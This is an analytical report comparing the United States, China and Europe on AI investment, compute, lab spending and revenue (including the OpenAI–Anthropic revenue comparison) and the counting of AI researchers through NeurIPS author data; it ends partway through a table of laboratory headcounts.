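European AI companies attracted $20.9bn of private investment in 2025, about 1.7 times the Chinese total. British companies received $5.9bn, French companies $4.4bn and German companies $3.9bn. Yet in Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters, China has nearly three times as much computing power as the European Union. China looks weaker than Europe on private investment because that measure excludes the spending by large companies and the state that pays for much of China's compute.

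Announced projects differ from recorded investment. In November 2025, Google announced a $6.4bn investment in German cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2029. Spread evenly over four years, that is $1.6bn a year, and none of it belongs in Germany's total for 2025. Google is also an American company, and its capex will include the money as it is spent. Counting the pledge as European spending and the capex as American spending would count the same money twice. ByteDance's planned $1.2bn data centre in Finland raises the same problem for China and Europe.

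In other countries too, pledges can be much larger than current investment. Indian AI companies attracted $4.1bn of private investment in 2025. That December, Microsoft pledged $17.5bn for AI infrastructure in India and Amazon pledged more than $35bn by 2030, although its plan also covers logistics. In Saudi Arabia, private investment was $2.0bn, while Amazon's cloud division and the Saudi company Humain announced a $5bn infrastructure deal. In the United States, the plan for Stargate, a data centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, ranged from $100bn to $500bn by 2029. Analysts should record these sums separately and count them as spending only when companies report the expenditure.

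### Ratios by measure

Private investment is the most relevant measure for comparing how easily start-ups can raise money, while company capex is more useful for comparing the capacity to build data centres. The public research estimates are too old and uncertain to show more than a rough order of magnitude.

| Measure | Period | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI | 2025 | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | 111 |
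| AI venture capital (CICC) | | $175bn | $6bn | 29 |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |
| Newly funded AI companies | 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Large companies' capex (Capital Group) | 2025 | $425bn | $57bn | 7.5 |
| Large companies' capex (Capital Group) | 2026, partly forecast | $791bn | $118bn | 6.7 |
| Private AI investment, cumulative | 2013–2025 | $757bn | $132bn | 5.7 |
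| Capex adjusted for local prices, hypothetical 60% imported | 2026, partly forecast | $791bn | $165bn | 4.8 |
| Public AI research | US 2020 plans, China 2018 | About $5bn | $2.0bn–$8.4bn | 0.6–2.5 |

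## How do smaller and newer AI developers compare with the largest?

Most smaller AI developers are still far behind the largest in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI in revenue, which pays for compute but is not itself an input. Its quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, although OpenAI was still planning to spend much more on compute that year.

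Until recently, outsiders had almost no financial accounts they could use to compare AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and, as private companies, did not have to publish what they paid. Google and Meta publish accounts, but these cover their whole businesses. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) disclosed their research costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

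### Compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers were using, whether they owned or rented it. Epoch AI considers these figures more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | OpenAI's memo and one large campus |
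| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Its two data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statements about who uses its chips |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into computing speed using the specifications of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably rented. It assumed that the figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other uses, the estimate could be up to 30% lower, at about 1.2 million H100e, which is no higher than Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic. But the Anthropic estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's memo, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. If OpenAI measured both companies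 in the same way, correcting for cooling and other uses would lower both estimates and barely change the ratio between them.

OpenAI's reported spending is consistent with the estimate of its compute. If that compute grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e over the year. OpenAI's cloud bill was reportedly $16bn, or about $2 per H100e per hour, which is a plausible rental price.

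The same check works less well for Anthropic. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, although it ended the year with about 70% as much compute. If the central estimates are right and its compute grew steadily, Anthropic would have paid only about $1.35 an hour. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for it only briefly. It also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap. Or the estimate of its compute may be too high.

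Google owns far more chips than any other company, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Meta's lab probably had less than OpenAI, because Meta also needs its chips to choose the posts and ads its users see.

Rental contracts can change the order quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15bn a year. Counting those 300,000 H100e as Anthropic's instead of xAI's in the year-end totals would raise Anthropic's lead over xAI from about 1.8-fold to more than 4-fold, with no new chips installed. xAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so it may not stay that far behind.

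The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, users of open-weight models and AI systems that don't work with language. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.9-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so everyone else's combined share fell.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

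Both companies reported their spending on R&D compute and publish most of their models. Epoch AI could therefore estimate how much of that spending went on the final training runs of released models, and compare the results with its earlier estimates for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5bn | $141m | $216m |
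| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480m | $32m | $27m |
| OpenAI's R&D compute spending ÷ this company's | 1 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI's spending on final runs ÷ this company's | 1 | 15 | 18 |

Like OpenAI, both Chinese companies used most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. MiniMax's gap with OpenAI looks less than half as large when measured by final training runs alone as when measured by all R&D compute.

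The table also understates the gap at any one date, because OpenAI's figure is from an earlier period. If OpenAI put half of its $16bn bill for 2025 into R&D, it spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9bn on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is more than 16 times what the two Chinese companies together spent on R&D compute in a year. This figure is an estimate because Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute between research and customers.

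The Chinese companies disclosed their total R&D compute spending but not the cost of each training run. Epoch AI calculated that cost from each model's training compute:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The estimated cost of the same run is nearly five times as high at 15% utilisation and $3.00 an hour as at 35% and $1.50. To decide which models each year's spending had paid for, Epoch AI matched the spending to models released one quarter later.

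That choice matters for Z.ai because it leaves out GLM-4-Plus, the very large run of August 2024. Even at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, a run of its estimated size would cost about $43m, more than all of Z.ai's final runs in the period Epoch AI studied. Either Z.ai spent much more on final runs in early 2024 than in the following year, or the estimate of GLM-4-Plus's training compute is too high.

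MiniMax's higher share for final training runs depends largely on its Hailuo video models. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for one of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5m and $51m. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, close to the share at the other two companies. The 12% is a lower limit because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total includes payments to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own hardware.

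We might expect followers to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and such wide ranges, we can't tell whether the prediction is right.

### What the $5.6m for DeepSeek-V3 covers

DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that training its V3 model cost $5.6m, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The figure is widely repeated as the cost of building V3, but DeepSeek stated that it covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

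The figure is believable for what it covers, since the chip-hours match the size of the model and its training data. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax and Z.ai, the same run would have cost $4.2m to $8.4m.

But the $5.6m is only part of what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of serving users. The 2,048 chips would have cost far more, about $61m at $30,000 each, although DeepSeek could keep using them long after the eight weeks it took to train V3.

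The disclosures by MiniMax and Z.ai allow a rough estimate of DeepSeek's total R&D compute spending on V3. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that spending, the total was between $25m and $58m. This assumes DeepSeek divided its spending in roughly the same way as the other three companies.

How cheap V3 looks depends on the American figure beside it:

| American figure | Amount | Multiple of $5.6m | What it covers |
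|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A few tens of millions of dollars | About 4–9, for $20m–$50m | Training one model |
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $480m | 86 | Final runs of several models |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5bn | About 900 | All research, experiments and final runs |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because both figures are for training a single model and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only two months after V3. But Anthropic's figure is vague and may not cover exactly the same stages of training. Comparing $5.6m with OpenAI's whole research budget exaggerates the difference at least a hundredfold.

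Epoch AI says similar claims about DeepSeek's R1 are often overstated too. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Its figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little further training.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Using compute more efficiently narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

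Epoch AI considers three ways a smaller developer might gain on the leader. The smaller developer could invent better methods, but testing them at scale takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Google made many of the most important advances. Copying the leader's methods saves some experiments, but leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their models. The most promising way is to train on text produced by the leader's model, which is loosely called distillation.

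Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. For example, Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other work.

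### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate instead of booked revenue. InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, puts Anthropic's run rate at $1bn at the end of 2024 and $9bn a year later. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $6bn and $20bn for the same dates.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic | OpenAI − Anthropic |
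|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6bn | $1bn | 6 | $5bn |
| End of 2025 | $20bn | $9bn | 2.2 | $11bn |
| Autumn 2026 | $50bn | $81bn | 0.6 | −$31bn |

During 2025 Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold and OpenAI's grew 3.3-fold, yet the absolute gap between them more than doubled. At those growth rates, the gap could shrink only once OpenAI's run rate was less than about 3.4 times Anthropic's. The ratio fell below that level during the year. Applied at the end of 2025, the parity formula projects that the two run rates would be equal in October 2026 if those growth rates continued.

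In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it perhaps the most likely outcome that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI sooner than that because its revenue run rate more than tripled to $30bn in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter Anthropic's revenue was $11.5bn and OpenAI's was $6.7bn.

When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be far above its booked revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic booked $4.59bn in 2025, about half of its run rate at the end of that year. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on the measure used. OpenAI's booked revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, while its run rate at the end of the year was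 2.2 times Anthropic's.

Few other AI developers have revenue on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as those two combined.

### The $70bn that became $50bn

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI seemed to have regained its revenue lead over Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65bn in July, while press reports put OpenAI's at $40bn in August and nearly $70bn in September. In October, however, OpenAI told investors that its run rate for September was almost $50bn.

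OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules. The $70bn figure was an attempt to state OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

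Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors took the $40bn revenue figure reported for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about, which gives $68bn. The $40bn already included partner sales, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. If revenue by OpenAI's own method also grew 70%, it rose from about $29bn to $50bn. Counting partner sales in full would then add 36% to 40% at both dates, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

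Reuters calculates that cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales Anthropic makes through them, and that those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Subtracting the partners' cut to put both companies on the same accounting method would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. Anthropic's end-of-September run rate in the table is interpolated between its July and October figures.

| Method, end of September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
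|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | About $75bn | $50bn |
| Partner sales in full | About $75bn | $70bn |
| After the partners' cut | About $69bn | $50bn–$70bn |

The last row gives a range because the sources disagree about how OpenAI counts partner sales. Mills reports that OpenAI records its share of certain partner sales, while Reuters reports that it leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. If OpenAI omits some of that income altogether, it has more than $50bn to spend.

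On these figures, Anthropic was probably ahead in September, though perhaps only slightly. Its lead has since become clearer. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81bn as of October 31 in a regulatory filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Subtracting 8% leaves about $75bn, which is more than OpenAI's highest figure for September. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50bn at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's lead would be in doubt only if cloud partners now take a much larger share of its revenue than in 2025, or if OpenAI's sales through partners have grown quickly since September.

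The evidence is also better than it was in the summer, when most figures came from unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed in an interview that its run rate was close to $50bn at the end of September. Anthropic's $81bn run rate appears in a public filing, but it relies on internal data that nobody outside the company has verified. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the two definitions are similar except in how they treat partner sales.

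### From revenue to compute

Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI but does not yet spend more on compute. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4bn, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Those figures imply an increase from about $4.4bn to $18.8bn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026. To match that, Anthropic would have to spend about $31bn in the fourth quarter, roughly three times what it spent in the third.

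If Anthropic's fourth quarter is like its third, its compute spending for 2026 will total about $29bn. The ratio of OpenAI's compute spending to Anthropic's would then fall from about 2.4 in 2025 to 1.7 in 2026, while the gap would grow from $9bn to $21bn. The two companies may define compute spending differently, and Brockman's figure for OpenAI was planned spending.

OpenAI can spend more on compute than it earns because investors cover the difference. Anthropic also depends on investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that two of them, Amazon and Google, also sell it computing power. Investment and compute spending therefore overlap here too.

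Developers also need time to turn revenue into compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and $70.7bn of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, nearly twice its annualized third-quarter compute spending.

Comparing total commitments is misleading because they cover different periods. Anthropic has committed $900.9bn, almost all of it for compute, and OpenAI has committed about $750bn. OpenAI's figure covers spending by the end of the decade, while about half of Anthropic's falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6bn by the end of 2030, about 60% of OpenAI's figure.

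## How are AI researchers counted, and is the balance shifting?

By most counts China is gaining on the United States in AI researchers, and by some it is already ahead. Among authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2019 the shares were 11% and 59%. But few of the Chinese researchers already established in America have returned to China. The counts also vary widely, with estimates for the United States ranging from 14,000 to 220,520.

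### Five ways to count researchers

| Method | Who is included | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | People named on accepted papers | Misses people whose employers don't publish |
| Publication databases | People with recent AI papers | Includes many students; depends on which papers count as AI |
| Career profiles and online output | People whose profiles, papers or code show AI work | Misses people without profiles; often covers China poorly |
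| Official research statistics | Staff who do research | Has no separate category for AI |
| Company staff and credit lists | Employees, or people credited on a model | Mixes researchers with other staff |

Governments count research staff under the Frascati Manual, the OECD's standard for research statistics. A headcount includes everyone who does research, while a full-time equivalent counts only the time they spend on it. A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on research adds 1 to the headcount and 0.4 to the full-time equivalent. None of the other methods adjusts for part-time research this way. But the manual only has categories for broad fields such as computer and information sciences, so official figures don't show how many people work on AI.

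Publication databases cover AI separately, and they show China far ahead. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, cites the data company Digital Science for 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. An earlier Digital Science report gave China 30,000, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. That 70% rise between editions is suspiciously fast. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports another count, in which China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, or about 20% a year. Digital Science may have widened its coverage or its definition between editions.

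Both databases list roughly 50,000 researchers in China, but they differ on which country leads. Zhang's article describes China as still closing a gap with the United States. If that gap is in the number of researchers, the American total must be above 52,000, nearly four times Digital Science's figure for the United States.

Carnegie's shares of NeurIPS authors, discussed below, also suggest that Digital Science's count of 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States is too low. If those shares hold for the whole conference, about 8,800 of its 2025 authors worked in the United States, which would be 63% of that count. The equivalent figure for China is 20%.

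Counting students also raises China's total. According to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of an Economist article, 47% of China's active researchers are students, compared with 30% in the West. Excluding students from Digital Science's totals would reduce China's lead from 3.6-fold to about 2.8-fold.

The figure of 220,520 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from a company called Zeki. Zeki looks for people who have produced AI research, datasets or models, and covers only people outside China. The report states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but these data cannot show whether it has more than China, the country most likely to surpass it. Fortune (2026) repeated the statement, with the words "by far", in an article about China's gains.

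India's standing depends even more on how selective the count is. It ranks second to the United States in Zeki's data, with 50,460 AI authors and inventors. But in a sample of 10,280 NeurIPS authors, only 411 had taken their first degree in India, and about 40 of those still worked there.

### First degree, workplace or citizenship

Even when researchers are counted only by where they work, the same person can count for different countries at different times. Kaiming He, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote the paper on deep residual learning while working in China, but at a laboratory owned by Microsoft. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes the paper as this century's most cited research. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and works part-time for Google DeepMind, so he counts towards the American total.

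Conference papers list an author's institution but not citizenship, so most studies use the country of the first degree as a proxy for origin. This misclassifies people who emigrate young. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, grew up in Sichuan but studied at Princeton, so she would count as American. The proxy also misses later changes of nationality. Citizenship matters for visas and security clearances, but it doesn't reliably show which country benefits from someone's work.

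The size of China's lead depends more on the rule for assigning researchers to countries than on any detail of the sampling. In 2025, NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China outnumbered those with one from the United States by more than four to one. When authors were counted by workplace, China led by only 1.2 to one.

Some counts use only a paper's first author, who has usually done most of the work. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a country ranking from The Economist that uses this method. In that ranking, 2025 was the first year in which more NeurIPS papers had first authors based in China than in either America or Europe. Counting only first authors gives a paper with 30 names the same weight as a paper with three, but it leaves out senior researchers, whose names often come last.

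### NeurIPS authors from 2019 to 2025

The longest comparable series began at MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reports MacroPolo's early finding that the number of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China rose almost tenfold, from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. The conference itself grew more than fivefold over the same period, so their share rose only from 14% to a quarter.

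MacroPolo (2020) launched the Global AI Talent Tracker with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. Both treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepted only 21.6% of papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022.

Many researchers never submit anything, so an acceptance rate of 20% doesn't put the authors in the top 20% of researchers. The label also covers more people every year. The acceptance rate was still about 25% in 2025, based on figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, but the conference accepted about four times as many papers as in 2019.

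After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* follows MacroPolo's method but covers 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, 40% of the total. The table combines its figures with 2019 shares from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and author counts from the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

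| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

The two editions give different workplace shares for 2022. MacroPolo originally put them at 28% for China and 42% for the United States, while The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie's figures as 27.1% and 46.4%. The American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 if we use Carnegie's figures for both years, but by only 8 if we use MacroPolo's figure for 2022. Carnegie's figures are the safer choice because the same team prepared both years.

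The share of authors working in China rose by 13.5 points over those three years, about half because more authors had started in China and half because a larger proportion of them stayed. The proportion of Chinese-educated authors who worked in China rose from 57% to 69%. If it had remained at 57%, China's share of the 2025 sample would have been about 34%, the same as the American share. The United States would probably still have been ahead, because some of the people who left China would presumably have gone there.

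The American share fell, but the number of authors working in the United States nearly doubled. Applying the shares to all the authors at each year's conference gives about 4,500 in the United States in 2022 and 8,800 in 2025. The number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. These increases do not measure growth in either country's workforce, because the conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A researcher whose paper was narrowly rejected in 2022 might have been accepted in 2025.

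The United States keeps 89% of the authors it educates, compared with 77% for South Korea, 60% for Europe and 10% for India, the lowest rate of any region in the study. The share of authors with a first degree from India fell from 6.2% to 4%, but their number doubled because the later sample was more than three times as large.

### Does China's lead survive the weaknesses of the data?

Carnegie's study covers more than 10,000 authors, so its random sampling error is less than two percentage points, compared with a lead of 6.4 points. The larger risk is that these authors are not a random sample. Hindustan Times notes that the study relied on people who keep structured online profiles with their education and current job. If Ma and Yang could trace 43% of authors in China but only 37% of those in the United States, the two countries' true shares would be equal. A difference of that size is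 possible, but authors in China may just as well be harder to trace.

The Economist's analysis is a useful check because it drew its sample differently. *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* summarises an article in which the newspaper's journalists applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference, written by almost 4,000 authors.

| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie | The Economist |
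|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese-educated authors who stayed | 69% | Nearly 70% |

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports the 37% and the retention rate, and The Economist gives the American share. In The Economist's figures, China leads by five points. Colleagues often write papers together, so 4,000 authors on 600 papers provide much less information than 4,000 people chosen separately. If each paper's authors all worked in one country, the margin of error on the lead would be nearly seven points. The Economist's result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as Carnegie's.

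Rankings of institutions are less stable than national shares. Peking University comes first in Carnegie's ranking, which Google led in 2022. According to KrASIA, AI World counted affiliations on every accepted paper and ranked Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third.

All these figures leave out researchers who don't publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and that much of America's leading talent now works in secretive laboratories. Both factors would exaggerate China's position. Ma and Yang accept that their sample has too many academics relative to people from industry, but they believe this distorts the trend for Europe and not for the United States or China.

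By workplace, China leads by about 1,600 authors across all of NeurIPS, but counting researchers who don't publish could erase that lead. OpenAI credited 483 people on GPT-5 alone, so three or four American teams of that size would be enough to close the gap, if none of their members published at NeurIPS and all would have done so under a more open employer. The number needed is probably higher, because some people at Chinese companies don't publish either. China therefore probably leads by workplace, but not certainly. Its lead by first degree is far too large for unpublished researchers to explain.

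### What an 89% fall in movement does to the stock

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The total number of researchers in the country has not fallen nearly as much. The report gives the absolute numbers as a net flow (arrivals minus departures), which peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025.

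Those numbers are twelve-month rolling averages, almost certainly of monthly figures. The values for other countries are whole numbers divided by 12, such as 2.08 for Denmark (25/12) and −16.92 for India (−203/12). Multiplying by 12 therefore gives the net number of people who moved in a year.

| Year | Monthly net flow | People per year | Share of the 2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (implied by the 89% fall) | 236 | 2,840 | 1.3% |
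| 2022 (peak) | 324.6 | 3,900 | 1.8% |
| 2024 (implied by the 80% fall) | 130 | 1,560 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | 0.14% |

The 2017 and 2024 rows assume that the two percentages describe net flow. If so, the 80% fall means that the United States gained about 1,250 fewer researchers in 2025 than in 2024, a difference equal to 0.6% of its stock of 220,520. Migration still added slightly to the stock. If net flow stayed at the 2025 level instead of the 2024 level for ten years, the country would have about 12,500 fewer researchers. That is under 6% of the present stock, and new American graduates could easily make up the difference.

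Net flow can also fall because more researchers leave, even if arrivals hold steady. Suppose 2,000 researchers moved to the United States in 2024 and 440 left, a net gain of 1,560. If 2,000 arrived again in 2025 but 1,688 left, the net gain would be 312, a fall of 80%. Stanford HAI's headline is about arrivals, but the series in the report doesn't separate arrivals from departures.

The figures may also miss the movement that matters most for the future. Zeki identifies people by their output, so it probably doesn't count a student who arrives before publishing anything as a migrant. A few hundred exceptional people could staff a leading laboratory, but they would hardly affect a stock of 220,520.

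Other countries' flows are tiny on this measure. India lost about 200 people in 2025, Canada lost 85 and Saudi Arabia gained 37. Saudi Arabia's gain was about 1% of its stock of only about 3,400 people, seven times the American rate.

Carnegie Endowment reports a much larger American gain, of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", and a Chinese loss of 1,729. These figures compare where researchers took their first degrees with where they work now, so they include some people who moved decades ago. In the sample, 5,903 authors had first degrees from China and about 4,174 worked there, which gives the reported loss of 1,729. The American gain fell from 27% of the 2022 sample to 21% of this one. The number of researchers gained rose from about 840 to 2,145, but the sample more than tripled.

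Carnegie's ratio of movement between the two countries needs similar care because it may depend on a small number of researchers in China. In 2022 there were 46 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for each American-educated one in China, and in 2025 there were 30. KrASIA reports that 38% of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 came from Chinese universities. If that share holds for Carnegie's 2022 sample, the sample included about 560 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, and a ratio of 46 would mean about 12 American-educated researchers in China. Six more in China would have lowered the ratio to 31.

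### Have Chinese researchers in America gone home?

To measure departures directly, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

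The sample has only 100 people, so the true share who went to China could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Even at the top of that range, fewer than one in five left in six years, a period that included the pandemic, visa restrictions and a series of failed prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang estimate that about 90% of Chinese researchers who took American doctorates stay long term, so the 2019 group was not unusual.

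Six years may be too short to judge who will stay, and some of the 87 may still leave. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a database of 10,969 researchers with profiles on the conference site OpenReview, finds that those who return tend to do so seven to ten years later. The study of the 87 also can't show whether new graduates are coming. Sheehan and Zhuang think America is keeping the people it has but attracting fewer new ones, and the rise in Chinese retention supports their view.

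The return rate is higher among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. According to The Economist, 12% of those in 2019 and 28% of those in 2025 had gone back to China. This is consistent with the follow-up because it includes people who went home straight after graduating, and so never joined the American workforce, as well as people who studied outside the United States.

In April 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published a study of 223 researchers named on the first five papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model developer. Fortune reports that nearly all had studied or trained in China, and about a quarter had also studied in the United States. In June 2026 the institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 people.

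| DeepSeek's authors | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Researchers named | 223 | 356 |
| Share never affiliated outside China | 55.2% | 53.5% |

The 53.5% is 145 of the 271 researchers whose affiliations were known. The share would be 65% if the other 85 had all stayed in China and 41% if none had. The finding that China can train many frontier researchers by itself holds in either case. But the core of the team has more experience abroad than the rest. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

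Hoover also found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile contributors had ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The sample can't support that general claim, because it consists of people who worked with a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America, 100 go home and 30 of those join one firm. A study of that firm would find that all 30 had returned, although 90% of the original group had stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for measuring the rate of return, because they chose their sample of 100 people by where they were at the start.

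Even a few returnees can matter. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

### How many researchers does a laboratory have?

Published figures for individual developers are mostly lists of names on papers and products, and each list follows its own rule.

| Organisation | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
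| Tencent | 992 | AI researchers in a count of publications |
| Alibaba | 633 | AI researchers in a count of publications |
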